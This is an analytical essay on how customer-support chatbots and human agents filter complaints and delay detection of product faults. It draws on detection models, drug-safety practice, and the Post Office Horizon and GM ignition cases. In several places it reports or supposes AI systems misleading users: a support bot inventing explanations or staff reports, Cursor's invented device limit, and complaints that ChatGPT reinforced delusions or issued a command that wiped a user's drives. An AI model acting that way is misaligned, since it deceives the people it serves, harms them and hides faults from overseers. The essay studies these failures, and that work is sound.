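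The marketing scholars Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt had argued the opposite in 1987. A dissatisfied customer who complains gives the company a chance to keep her, which is often cheaper than finding a new customer. Fornell (2018) recalls that his doctoral adviser looked puzzled when he concluded that profit-maximising firms should try to maximise complaints. He meant complaints relative to the number of dissatisfied customers, so a company can't follow his advice by making a worse product. A follow-up paper, *A Model for Customer Complaint Management* (Fornell and Wernerfelt, 1988), worked out how much compensation and effort is profitable under monopoly and under competition between a few firms, and compared complaint handling with advertising and lower prices.

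A single calculation combines the two arguments. In the example above, the company saves $50 on each customer who stops at the first level. Suppose each customer who stays will bring in $200 of future profit. Making complaints difficult is then profitable only if it drives away fewer than one in four of the customers who stop at the first level, since a quarter of $200 is $50. If future profit per customer is $1,000, the limit is one in 20.

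Dukes and Zhu's argument is strongest where customers have nowhere else to go or are worth little to the company, while Fornell and Wernerfelt's is strongest where customers are valuable and can leave easily, as Hirschman's theory of exit would suggest. *Why is customer service so bad?* concludes that companies with few competitors may find it worthwhile to alienate angry customers. Zhu told the Star Tribune, according to RetailWire, that businesses competing for market share often prioritize customer service.

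The best data on the question come from *Turning Complaining Customers into Loyal Customers* (Morgeson, Hult and colleagues, 2020), which covers 35,597 complaining customers of US companies over ten years. Customers' ratings of how well a company had handled their complaint were more strongly linked to their loyalty in more competitive industries, in faster-growing economies and for luxury products, and less strongly for manufactured goods. The sample contains only people who complained, so it can't show what companies lose when customers give up before reaching anyone.

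Paying customers can easily switch to another AI assistant, so developers have good reason to handle their complaints well. Developers have less reason to pay for a person to answer free users, although a free user's report of a fault may be just as useful as a paying customer's.

The calculation above also leaves out what a complaint could reveal about other customers. In the original tax example, 200 of the 1,000 affected users noticed the missing deduction. If a quarter of those 200 leave, and each would have brought in $200, the company loses $10,000. An early complaint that led to a repair could have prevented much of that loss. But the support department sees a $50 saving and a resolved conversation. The cancellations come months later, and nobody is likely to trace them to a support chat.

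## How much later is a failure noticed when complaints are filtered?

If no automatic alarm catches a fault, it lasts until somebody reports it and somebody else takes notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert had fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. Infrastructure failures took minutes to hours to detect on average, while the slowest class took months. The sample leans towards incidents with documented harm, so the proportions may differ for ordinary faults.

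When a support channel loses reports, failures take longer to notice. In a simple model, the added delay depends more on which reports are lost than on how many.

### A model of the delay

Suppose a company counts complaints of one kind, such as "my refund looks wrong". It knows from experience that it receives *b* of them on an ordinary day, for various reasons. A fault then adds *s* complaints a day. Before the company takes engineers off other work, it wants to be confident that the increase is not just chance.

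After *t* days, the fault has added *s* × *t* reports. The ordinary complaints should have come to about *b* × *t*, but chance will typically move that total by its square root, as in the Claude Code example. (This is the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution, which describes random, independent arrivals.) The alarm sounds when the excess reaches *k* standard deviations:

*s* × *t* = *k* × √(*b* × *t*)

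Squaring both sides and solving for *t* gives the delay in days:

*t* = *k*² × *b* / *s*²

Now put a chatbot in front of the count. It lets through a share *g* of the reports about the fault and a share *f* of all the other complaints, so *s* shrinks to *g* × *s* and *b* shrinks to *f* × *b*:

*t* = *k*² × *b* × *f* / (*g*² × *s*²)

To apply this to the tax assistant, suppose the company is bigger than before, again with made-up figures. The February update affects 2,000 users a day, and half of them notice. Of those, 33% complain (the overall rate in the 1975 household survey), and the support desk files 30% of the complaints under the right heading. That leaves 99 fault reports a day under that heading, along with 400 unrelated complaints.

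The company sets *k* at 5, which is strict, because it watches many headings at once. If it checked 1,000 headings every day for a year, chance alone would push roughly 500 of those checks past three standard deviations, but probably none past five.

| What the chatbot lets through | Fault reports a day | Other complaints a day | Days until the alarm | Users affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
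| Everything | 99 | 400 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 17.5% of everything | 17 | 70 | 6 | 12,000 |
| 2% of everything | 2 | 8 | 51 | 102,000 |
| 2% of fault reports, 17.5% of the rest | 2 | 70 | 446 | 890,000 |
| All fault reports, 17.5% of the rest | 99 | 70 | 0.2 | 360 |

The second and third rows show even loss, in which a complaint's chance of getting through doesn't depend on its subject. For example, if half of all customers give up on the bot and 35% of the remaining complaints reach the count, 17.5% get through. The fourth row shows selective loss, in which the bot has a convincing explanation for this particular fault, perhaps an article on why refunds vary. Nearly everyone who reports the fault either accepts the explanation or gives up, while other complaints get through as before.

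Selective loss delays detection far more than even loss. The company receives 72 complaints a day in the fourth row and 10 in the third, but takes almost nine times as long to notice the fault in the fourth. Under even loss, the fault still accounts for a fifth of the complaints, and the company needs about 100 fault reports among 400 others to notice it, however slowly they arrive. Under selective loss, the fault accounts for less than 3% of the complaints, and the company needs about 880 fault reports among 31,000 others. In the formula, even loss makes *f* equal to *g*, so halving both doubles the delay, while halving only *g* quadruples it.

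For a tax product, a delay of 446 days effectively means the failure is never noticed. If the update comes out ten weeks before the filing deadline, about 139 reports of the fault will have passed the filter by then, along with 4,900 other reports. That excess is two standard deviations, which occurs fairly often by chance. By the deadline, 140,000 users will have received an incorrect return.

The last row shows that a support chatbot can also speed up detection. If it settles ordinary complaints and passes on every report of the fault, the company notices within about four hours, because fewer ordinary complaints obscure the fault reports. The chatbot neither speeds up nor delays detection when *g* equals the square root of *f*. For example, a bot that removes 82.5% of the ordinary complaints doesn't delay detection as long as it passes on at least 42% of the fault reports.

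Better sorting has the same effect. Suppose the company in the fourth row could pick out complaints that mention a deduction, and these included all the surviving fault reports but only a twentieth of the other complaints. The delay would fall from 446 days to 22.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that the company knows its normal level of complaints exactly. In the fourth row, the fault raises the total by less than 3%, and a small rise in the number of customers would do the same. The company can't tell the two apart, however long it waits, unless it adjusts for the number of customers. Anthropic had this difficulty with complaints about Claude Code.

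In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the company counts complaints without reading them. An engineer who happened to read "your update dropped my deduction" could check the update that afternoon.

### When one report is enough

Counting complaints suits faults that are common and mild. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking essential medicine, the company should not wait for complaints to rise five standard deviations above normal.

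Drug regulators have long made this distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005), says that even a single well-documented case can be a safety signal, particularly if the event is extremely rare among people who don't take the drug or happened again when the patient restarted it. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of medical conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Regulators use the list to pick out reports that deserve attention "irrespective of statistical criteria", according to the agency's *Signal management*. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, for which a single report would mean little.

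The formula above fails for such events because, with almost no background, it gives a delay of almost zero, even though the company still has to wait for at least one report to get through. If users send one report of a grave harm each month and the channel passes 17.5% of them, the first will arrive after about six months on average. If the channel passes 2%, the average wait is more than four years. If five people report the same grave harm, the chance that at least one report gets through is 62% at the 17.5% rate and 10% at the 2% rate.

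A single report also needs enough detail for someone to investigate it. The FDA asks for a description of the event and when it began, the dose, other medicines, the patient's age, sex and medical history, the outcome, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. For an AI system, the equivalents would be the full transcript, the date, the model version, what the user did next, and whether the behaviour recurs when someone sends the same messages again. Checking for recurrence is easier with software than with drugs because engineers can repeat a conversation without endangering anyone, although a model may answer differently the second time.

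Allan Brooks gave OpenAI most of this when he emailed its support desk about his three weeks of delusion. Under a rule like the European one, his email would have gone to an investigator because of what it described, regardless of how many similar emails the company had received.

A single report rarely proves anything, but it only has to justify an investigation. The FDA warns that one case is seldom enough to be highly certain that a drug caused an adverse event, and people can also misremember or invent things. When the reported harm is grave, though, investigating a false report usually does little harm compared with ignoring a true one.

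### Testing reports as they arrive

For more common harms, statisticians have ways to find patterns in incomplete reports. In the method the FDA describes, an analyst calculates what fraction of the reports about one drug mention a harm such as liver failure, then compares it with the fraction for all drugs. If the figures are 4% and 1%, the drug gets a score of about four. Analysts investigate scores above a threshold they have chosen.

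Lost reports distort this comparison when some kinds are lost more often than others. If half of all the reports about a drug are lost evenly across kinds, the fraction doesn't change. FDA notes that reporting biases can differ between products and change over time, and concludes that nobody can predict their effect on the scores. In the tax example, a bot that explains away one fault would lower the fraction that the analyst was watching.

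Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed tests for whether a group is experiencing more than its share of harm. An analyst can update the tests with every new report. The analyst needs to know the group's share of all users and compares it with the group's share of the reports. If the share of reports is higher by more than a chosen factor, the test should eventually flag the group.

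An analyst who checks after every report will sooner or later see a pattern that is only chance. One of the tests solves this problem with an imaginary bet. Suppose young men are 8% of the people who received a vaccine, and the analyst wants to know whether they send more than 16% of the reports, twice their share. She starts with $1. At the highest stake, each report from a young man multiplies her money by 1.84, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.84. If young men send exactly 16% of the reports, she will on average neither gain nor lose. If they send half of them, she will typically have $290 after about 26 reports.

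The chance that her money ever reaches $290 by luck is at most one in 290, however often she looks. She is testing 29 groups, so the chance that she ever wrongly flags any of them is at most 10%.

The researchers ran their tests on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in VAERS, the US vaccine database, in the order they arrived. With a factor of two, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, a point reached between 22 February and 28 March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month US regulators authorised vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds. The researchers think such a test might have found the pattern with less data than the original studies used. But they had already picked out the reports that mentioned myocarditis, and an analyst at the time would first have needed a reason to look for it.

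Their second dataset covered about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders in 2019. Earlier journalism had found racial disparities in approvals there, even among applicants with healthy finances. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. If everyone who was refused a loan complained, the betting test needed an average of 519 reports to flag a group that sent at least 1.2 times its share. When the factor was raised to 1.8, the test needed nearly 10,000. As in the simple model, small differences take many reports to detect because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

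The results also depended on who complained. In one simulation, the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, though they had the least reason to feel wronged. One of the quicker tests then flagged a group after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged were on average only 5% more likely than other applicants to have suffered the harm in question.

These tests still work if groups differ somewhat in how readily they report, provided the analyst can put a limit on the difference. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of the reports. If no group's reports are inflated by more than 25% relative to the harm it suffers, that group must experience at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

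A chatbot can break this assumption. Some older bank chatbots recognised disputes only when customers used particular words. Suppose customers with limited English suffer twice the average rate of harm, but such a bot passes on their reports at half the average rate. The two effects cancel, so the group's share of the reports equals its share of the customers, and even a million reports would give no grounds for flagging the group. Selective loss therefore prevents the alarm here, rather than delaying it as in the simple model.

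The tests also require a record of which group each report came from. A support chat may not record a customer's age or first language, but it could more easily record technical details, and the groups don't have to be demographic. The tax company could compare users who claimed a particular deduction with everyone else, as long as each complaint recorded whether the user had claimed it.

### Building a system around the reports

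A statistical test is useful only if someone collects suitable reports and acts on the result. Dai and colleagues propose a framework for this called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a specific AI system report their experiences, the organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time to evaluate the system, and certain results lead to action. For the tax assistant, the company might decide in advance that engineers will examine the latest update whenever users with one type of deduction send more than twice their share of complaints.

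An ordinary support desk does only the first of these things, and does it to close each case. Schemes for reporting security flaws or bugs in AI systems come closer, but Dai and colleagues say these schemes also usually handle each report separately. They know of no public scheme in mainstream use for AI that meets their full definition.

The developer, a business customer or an outside body could run a system for collecting reports of failures. A developer knows when it released each update and can withdraw it, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them to itself. A hospital that uses an AI tool to write up appointments can collect doctors' complaints and press the supplier for changes. An outside body can publish what it finds or go to court, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

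Two projects outside customer support suggest that combined reports can be influential. The non-profit Mozilla asked volunteers to use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which gathers pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. However, both projects set out to measure something specific, so they are weaker evidence that combined reports would reveal a fault nobody had thought of.

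*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked how the topics on a large ChatGPT forum changed around product releases, without fixing the topics in advance. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an analyst could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. Public posts alone could not show whether the new model caused the change, or how many people used ChatGPT in this way.

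Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may be noisy, that groups may organise campaigns to distort them, and that many people will not know the scheme exists or will find it too much trouble to use. A support chatbot could help with the last problem, since customers already use it when something is wrong. But if the chatbot decides which conversations count as reports, the scheme will miss the kinds of complaints that the chatbot tends to filter out.

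### Measuring how much goes unreported

A company could correct for lost reports if it knew how many it was losing. That number is hard to estimate because a low count can mean either that little has gone wrong or that few people are reporting problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) distinguishes these cases using duplicate reports.

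They studied problems that residents report to a city, such as fallen branches and damaged trees. The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch exists, and any further reports before an inspector arrives show how readily people in that place report such things. The city can use the rate of these further reports to estimate the average delay before a first report, without knowing when any branch fell. Suppose that ten branches in one neighbourhood lie for a combined 100 days after their first reports and attract 20 more reports in that time. People there report a branch at a rate of 0.2 times a day, so a branch probably lay there for five days on average before anyone reported it.

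The researchers applied the method to about 223,000 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are often underground, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates reported problems faster, which fits the class differences in the 1975 survey of complaints. The researchers also checked the method against storm damage, which they could date roughly.

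For the most dangerous problems, the wait for a first report was comparable to the waits for an inspection and for repairs. A city or software company that measured only its response time after the first report would miss much of the total delay.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could work for software bugs reported on public sites such as GitHub, where several people may independently find the same bug. But a support chatbot interferes with each condition the method needs.

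Somebody has to recognise that several reports are about the same fault. City agencies log duplicates because they need to know which reports refer to the same tree. A chatbot handles each conversation separately, and perhaps nobody ever links them.

The reports also have to be independent. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. Users of an AI product often discuss problems online. A post can discourage further reports, as probably happened with Cursor's invented device limit, or it can prompt hundreds in an afternoon.

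Finally, a user's chance of getting a report through must be the same before and after the first report arrives. This may not hold, because many support bots learn from earlier cases. Suppose the first complaint about the missing deduction reaches an employee within hours of the fault's start, and the employee writes a help article explaining that refunds vary. The bot then uses the article to answer everyone who complains later, so duplicates stop reaching employees. An analyst who saw no duplicates would conclude that users rarely report this kind of fault, and would wrongly infer that the first complaint came long after the fault began.

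If the bot's behaviour stayed the same and someone linked the duplicate reports, the method could measure how much the bot lowers the rate at which reports reach the company. The estimated rate would cover only the reports that got through, so the company could compare the rates for similar faults before and after it introduced the bot. The company would learn nothing about faults for which the bot had stopped every report, because the method needs a first report to start.

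## Do human agents pass on more than chatbots do?

Companies were losing complaints long before they had chatbots. If human agents passed on only a small part of what customers told them, a company that replaces them with software may lose little information and could even learn more. Research on how people handle complaints goes back more than 40 years, and most of it is unfavorable.

### Complaint departments with little influence

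By 1981 almost every large US company that sold to consumers had a complaints department. In *Increasing the Organizational Influence of Corporate Consumer Affairs Departments*, Fornell (1981) thought these departments should have given firms early warning of problems, but most had little say over product quality, prices or advertising. He relied on earlier studies rather than surveying companies himself.

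Many firms simply wanted fewer complaints, and the easiest way to reduce them was to make complaining harder. Fornell describes airlines that stopped putting complaint forms in seat pockets because passengers filled in so many. A major oil company disconnected a free telephone line because it didn't want to pay staff to answer it. Complaints to the company's motor club, which still had a free number, then increased, probably because some customers called there instead.

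Three years later Fornell and Robert Westbrook studied the managers of such departments. Homburg and Fürst (2007) report in *See no evil, hear no evil, speak no evil* that these managers became more reluctant to pass on complaint data as the relative number of complaints rose, partly because people who bring bad news lose standing. This could hide the worst faults. If a department halved the share of complaints it passed on each time complaints doubled, senior managers would receive the same number of complaints about a serious fault as about a minor one.

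*When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) reports that 44% of complainants were satisfied with the response in 1976, but only 40% were in surveys from 2003 to 2015, even though companies had spent billions of dollars on call centres, training and customer surveys in between. Among those who got anything in response to their complaint in 2015, 81% wanted an assurance that the problem would not happen again, and 15% received one. An agent can honestly give that assurance only if somebody has found the cause. But customers' expectations may have risen since 1976, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether a complaint reached an engineer.

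### Defensive companies

Homburg and Fürst wanted to explain why firms handle complaints badly when handling them well seems profitable. They borrowed the idea of defence mechanisms from psychology. In their account, employees see a complaint as a threat to their reputation, resources or job, and protect themselves in one of seven ways:

1. The firm offers no suitable way to complain, or doesn't tell customers about it.
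2. Employees are rude to people who complain, or blame them for the problem.
3. Front-line employees withhold complaints from the manager responsible, or distort them.
4. Complaints also disappear or change on the way to senior managers.
5. The firm responds late or not at all, or offers too little.
6. Nobody analyses the complaints to find their causes.
7. Senior managers ignore the results when they make decisions.

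The researchers sent questionnaires to the managers responsible for complaints at 1,707 firms, each with at least 200 employees and $50 million in revenue. They received 379 usable replies. At 110 of the firms, the manager also supplied a list of customers who had recently complained, and interviewers telephoned five customers of each firm.

Customers of the more defensive firms were less satisfied with how the firm had handled their complaint and less likely to think it was trying to prevent the problem from recurring. Both ratings were about a third of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in defensiveness. Defensiveness explained only 12% of the variation in each rating, but the result is fairly convincing because managers rated the defensiveness and customers rated the outcome.

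Firms were much less defensive if their leaders took complaints seriously, trained employees to deal with them and judged employees by customer-focused goals. These practices and a customer-oriented culture together explained 68% of the differences in defensiveness. That figure may be too high, because the same manager answered the questions about defensiveness and those about practices and culture. The study doesn't report how many firms were defensive or what share of complaints they lost.

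### Employees who decide what to report

*Service employees' willingness to report complaints scale* (Walsh, Northington and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that 45% of customers complain informally to front-line employees, while only 1–5% complain directly to management. What managers learn therefore depends largely on whether those employees pass the complaints on.

Luria, Gal and Yagil (2009), in *Employees' willingness to report service complaints*, found that employees have a lot of discretion over whether to report complaints, even formal ones. The researchers asked service employees in Israel about particular complaints and what they had done with them, then interviewed 30 employees and three managers in more detail. Employees considered how reporting would help or harm them, the customer's motives, and whether the complaint was justified.

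A report of a new software fault could easily fail that last test. An employee at the tax company who has never heard of the missing deduction may well assume that the customer misread the form. That assumption would be reasonable, since most customers who ask about a small refund have not found a bug.

Good service can also stop a complaint from going further. Walsh, Yang and colleagues (2014) surveyed employees in Germany and China for *The effect of job-related demands and resources on service employees' willingness*. Employees were less willing to report complaints if they had more authority to act on their own or dealt with unfriendly customers. They were more willing if they had support from a supervisor or, surprisingly, a heavy workload.

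The finding about authority makes sense because an employee who can solve a problem on the spot has less reason to report it. The customer leaves satisfied, but the next customer has the same problem. Much the same is true of a support bot that can pay refunds.

In a university press release, Schönfelder's *Why companies don't learn from their mistakes* (2015), Walsh said that three out of four complaints to service employees don't reach the line manager. The release doesn't give the source of this figure, and the survey of 363 German and 213 Chinese employees measured willingness to report, not what happened to actual complaints.

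Employees describe themselves more favourably. The 232 Germans who tested the reporting scale gave an average answer of about 2, where 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 "strongly disagree", so most apparently considered themselves willing to report. Research assistants recruited them through relatives and acquaintances, and few people will admit to hiding complaints. To settle the matter, someone would need to count the complaints customers made and check how many reached a manager.

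### What the Post Office told its postmasters

Horizon is accounting software that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999. It isn't AI, but it produced plausible wrong answers. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), bugs sometimes made it show losses that had not occurred. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, discovered this before the rollout, and a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known.

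Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began to complain almost immediately. The Post Office insisted that the data were accurate and held postmasters liable for the supposed losses. Between 2000 and 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on those data. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. A group of about 555 claimants won two court judgments in 2019, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 claimants were eligible for the compensation schemes.

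Postmasters with an unexplained shortfall could phone a helpline and speak to a person. At the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's public hearings in 2022, several recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. One of them, Jo Hamilton, said a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions. These are witnesses' accounts, not findings by the inquiry. The *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the inquiry has examined how the Post Office handled reported shortfalls, but its findings on this have not been published. The inquiry is still giving the people it criticises a chance to respond to the remaining volumes.

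If the witnesses are right, the helpline made it particularly unlikely that anyone would link similar reports. A postmaster who believes she is the only one with a problem will suspect her own bookkeeping and has no reason to look for others. The call handler may have believed it too, since someone who sees one case at a time can't tell that there are hundreds. A chatbot with access only to its current conversation can't tell either, and could tell every caller that they are the only one.

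A helpline that passed on reports more faithfully might still have changed little. Postmasters complained for years, increasingly loudly and with support from Members of Parliament. They had a far stronger reason to persist than a customer who had lost $60. Their complaints reached the organisation, but people with authority rejected them. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, conceded in a Post Office (2025) statement that it "did not listen to postmasters".

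### How General Motors labelled a stalling car

At General Motors, engineers put a fault in the wrong category. In some of the company's small cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of position and stall the engine. The engineers knew of such stalls by 2005. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that they had treated the fault as a matter of customer convenience instead of safety. They thought that a driver could still steer and stop a stalled car, and didn't realise that turning the key out of position also disabled the airbags.

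Because the problem was labeled an inconvenience, GM weighed the cost of fixing it against the benefit. It did not begin to recall the cars until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

In 2005 GM sent its dealers a bulletin advising drivers to take heavy items off their key rings. It did not contain the word "stall". The employee who drafted the bulletin told investigators that GM generally avoided the word in bulletins because it might suggest a safety problem. A mechanic who searched the bulletins for "stall" after a customer's complaint would not have found this one.

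Drivers described what had happened, employees recorded it, and engineers discussed it, but under a heading that made it look unimportant, so the complaints could be overlooked without anyone hiding them. A chatbot that has to choose between "convenience" and "safety" could easily choose the same heading, especially if it learned the categories from past cases.

### Software that reads every conversation

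A company can store everything a customer tells a chatbot, whereas a human agent often records only a short summary. When reviewers tried to check what the Post Office's helpline had told particular postmasters, they had to search for the right call and handler. If a postmaster had not given specifics of the advice, the reviewers could not investigate further. With a full transcript, they could have read the advice.

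Stored conversations are of little use if nobody reads them, and until recently it was impractical for any company to read them all. OpenAI's *Empowering teams to unlock insights faster at OpenAI* (2025) describes an internal tool for analysing support tickets. OpenAI receives millions of them a year, and studying them in detail used to take a data scientist weeks. Now classifiers sort the tickets by product area and theme, and GPT-5 summarises the raw text and writes reports. An employee can ask in ordinary English what is causing tickets this quarter and get an answer within minutes.

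When businesses became slower to adopt ChatGPT's "connectors", which link it to other software, the tool traced the problem to a buggy set-up process. Engineers could then give the repair priority. The tool also flagged delays in generating images. After GPT-5 launched, product teams had a summary of the main themes in users' feedback within days instead of weeks.

OpenAI already knew that something was wrong with the connectors, because adoption had slowed. The tool helped explain the problem, which is valuable but easier than finding a fault that nobody suspects. Someone at the tax company might learn about the deduction by asking such a tool why customers were complaining about refunds, but she would first have to think of asking about refunds. Software that listed new or growing complaints without being asked would come closer to an alarm.

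OpenAI checked the tool in two ways. At first, operations staff classified tickets by hand and data scientists built separate models for comparison, and "the results lined up". Later, managers compared the tool's findings with what they were already hearing from customers, and trusted it more when the two matched. The first check is better, although OpenAI gives no error rates. The second mostly tests whether the tool's findings match what managers already believe, so an accurate report of an unforeseen fault would fail it.

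Reports of faults are rare, so even a model with a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the tax company has 100,000 support conversations in a month, of which 200 describe a fault. A model that recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 180 correct flags and 998 false ones. That would still leave only 1,178 conversations to read instead of 100,000. If the correct flags concern the same deduction and the false ones are scattered over many subjects, grouping them by subject would make the fault stand out.

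It is unclear whether 90% is realistic. Intercom's small model missed only about 9% of negative replies, but an unhappy customer is probably easier to recognise than one who has found a fault without realising it.

### The same mistake in every conversation

Human agents differ in what they notice and what they bother to report. This makes them unreliable, but when one agent misses a fault, another may report it, whereas a single model may make the same mistake every time.

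Suppose 20 customers report the missing deduction to 20 different employees, each of whom independently has a 25% chance of passing the report on. On average, five reports get through, and the chance that none does is about 0.3% (0.75^20). If one model handles all 20 conversations instead, it might recognise either every report of a given kind of fault or none of them. If it recognises a quarter of all kinds of fault, the average is still five reports, but the chance that none gets through is 75%.

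Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, since customers describe the same fault in different words and a model may recognise some of them. Human agents aren't fully independent either. At the Post Office, they worked for an organisation that maintained in every case that Horizon was right. GM's employees shared a habit of avoiding the word "stall". Instructions from management can lead a thousand people to overlook the same fault, but a company that relies on one model can overlook a fault in the same way without any such instruction.

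A company can reduce this risk by having a second model, or a person, read a random sample of the conversations in which the first model found nothing. This second reviewer would work from different instructions and sources of information than the first.

### Support staff as observers

OpenAI also relies on its support staff to notice what its software misses. *Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI* (2025) describes how support staff flag conversations that should become test cases. When they see a new pattern, they can propose a classifier for it and put it into use. Automated tests based on their examples then run continuously on the support system. Shimul Sachdeva, an engineering manager at OpenAI, says that support staff "have an ear to the ground that we don't".

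OpenAI recognises support employees for improving the system as well as for closing cases, which gives them a reason to report problems. This fits Homburg and Fürst's finding that firms are less defensive when they train and reward staff for dealing well with complaints. In an ordinary call centre, an employee's note about a strange complaint might go no further than her supervisor. If an OpenAI employee turns such a note into a classifier, the software can look for the same pattern in all later conversations.

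Most of the examples, however, are about the quality of support. The tests check whether an answer resolves the issue politely, clearly and consistently. OpenAI says that patterns also influence product design, but gives no example of an employee's flag leading to a fix in ChatGPT. When Allan Brooks reported psychological harm in 2025, the support desk sent him advice about personalisation settings.

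The scheme also depends on employees seeing enough conversations to notice something odd. As the software resolves more cases by itself, employees see fewer, mainly those in which the customer asked for a person or became angry. They will not see a fault that the bot politely explains away. OpenAI could partly solve this by having employees read a random sample of finished conversations.

### AI in working call centres

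Two large field studies have measured how AI affects call centres, though neither was designed to study fault detection. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and customers asked for a manager less often.

Fewer requests for a manager may well mean better answers, since the less skilled agents improved most. But some customers who ask for a manager have a problem that the agent doesn't understand, and the suggested replies come from earlier conversations. If a well-phrased suggestion satisfies such a customer without solving the problem, the manager loses a chance to hear about it. In this study, a person still read every message and could notice that a suggestion didn't fit.

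In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a telecommunications company that replaced its push-button phone menu with an AI system that understood speech. Demand for human agents rose temporarily, but complaints about the service fell and stayed lower. Complaints and requests for human agents both increased when the system failed to recognise what callers said.

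This is good evidence that a better machine can annoy customers less than a worse one. It doesn't show that a machine serves them better than a person, because the company had not replaced its human agents. The fall in complaints about the phone service also doesn't show whether reports of other faults reached its engineers. To find out, a company could plant a known, harmless fault, send some customers to human agents and others to a bot, and compare how many reports from each group reach its engineers.

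### What automation changes

Automation removes some of the losses in the human channel but leaves others as they were, and it adds a few of its own.

| Cause of the loss | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| An employee hides a complaint to protect herself | Largely removed, since the bot has no job to lose and the company can keep the transcript |
| An employee is rude or writes down only part of the story | Largely removed |
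| The agent solves one customer's problem and reports nothing | Unchanged, unless the software records the cause |
| The company's categories make a fault look trivial | Unchanged in the categories themselves, but software can search the original words |
| Managers don't want to hear bad news | Unchanged |
| One mistake affects every conversation about a fault | Added, or made worse |
| Fewer employees see what customers write | Added |
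| The bot invents an explanation or a report to staff | Mostly added, although people can also do this |

Many companies put a chatbot in front of their human agents rather than replacing them, so a report can be lost at either stage. Suppose 100 customers report the missing deduction. If Walsh's figure is right and applies here, human agents alone would pass on 25 of these reports. If a chatbot hands over only 24% of the conversations to the same agents, as Fin's average resolution rate of 76% would roughly imply, they would pass on six. But if the company also uses a model that reads every conversation and recognises 90% of the reports, it would find 90.

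Human agents therefore set a low standard for passing on faults, and a company could probably do much better by reading its stored conversations. If it looks only at its resolution rate, it will probably do worse than before. Reading the conversations takes some computing power and a few employees to check the results. It also creates a written record of faults the company knew about, which managers like those at the Post Office might prefer not to have.

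## Do regulators, public posts and the law make up for what a company does not hear?

A customer who gets nowhere with a company can complain to a regulator, post online or hire a lawyer. Any of these can put pressure on managers who would rather not know about a fault. But they recover only a small and atypical share of the fault reports that support desks lose, and the laws on customer service and AI incidents do little to recover the rest.

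### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and accepts complaints about almost any business. Journalists have used public records requests to obtain three sets of complaints about AI products. In October 2025, WIRED reported on 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, which the agency received between January 2023 and August 2025. Gizmodo requested about a year's worth of complaints and received 93. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints concerning OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The sets overlap, so adding the totals would count some complaints more than once.

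These numbers are very small compared with ChatGPT's user base, which was about 700 million people a week when Gizmodo published its article. Even if only a tenth of them lived in the United States, the FTC received about one complaint a year for every 750,000 US users.

Most of the complaints WIRED saw were ordinary, such as trouble cancelling a subscription. In FedScoop's set, some people objected to usage limits they hadn't known about, or to the removal of an older model they relied on. Other complaints describe specific faults. According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT gave bad advice on feeding a puppy and cleaning a washing machine, and the complainants reported a sick dog and burning skin. A subscriber in Taiwan wrote that a command from ChatGPT had wiped their storage drives, including evidence for a lawsuit. Several of the most serious complaints allege that ChatGPT reinforced someone's delusions.

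Some complaints aren't about an AI company. One, about the loss of more than $8,000 to a fake job reviewing hotels, is in the OpenAI file because the fraudsters' website had "openai" in its address. Other people had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services.

Many complainants had tried the company first. The subscriber in Taiwan wrote that OpenAI had provided no human support, and a customer on Anthropic's $100-a-month plan had contacted support repeatedly without an answer. OpenAI told WIRED that it has trained support staff who look for sensitive cases and pass them to its safety teams when necessary. The subscriber's account and OpenAI's could both be true, because staff can assess only the messages that reach them.

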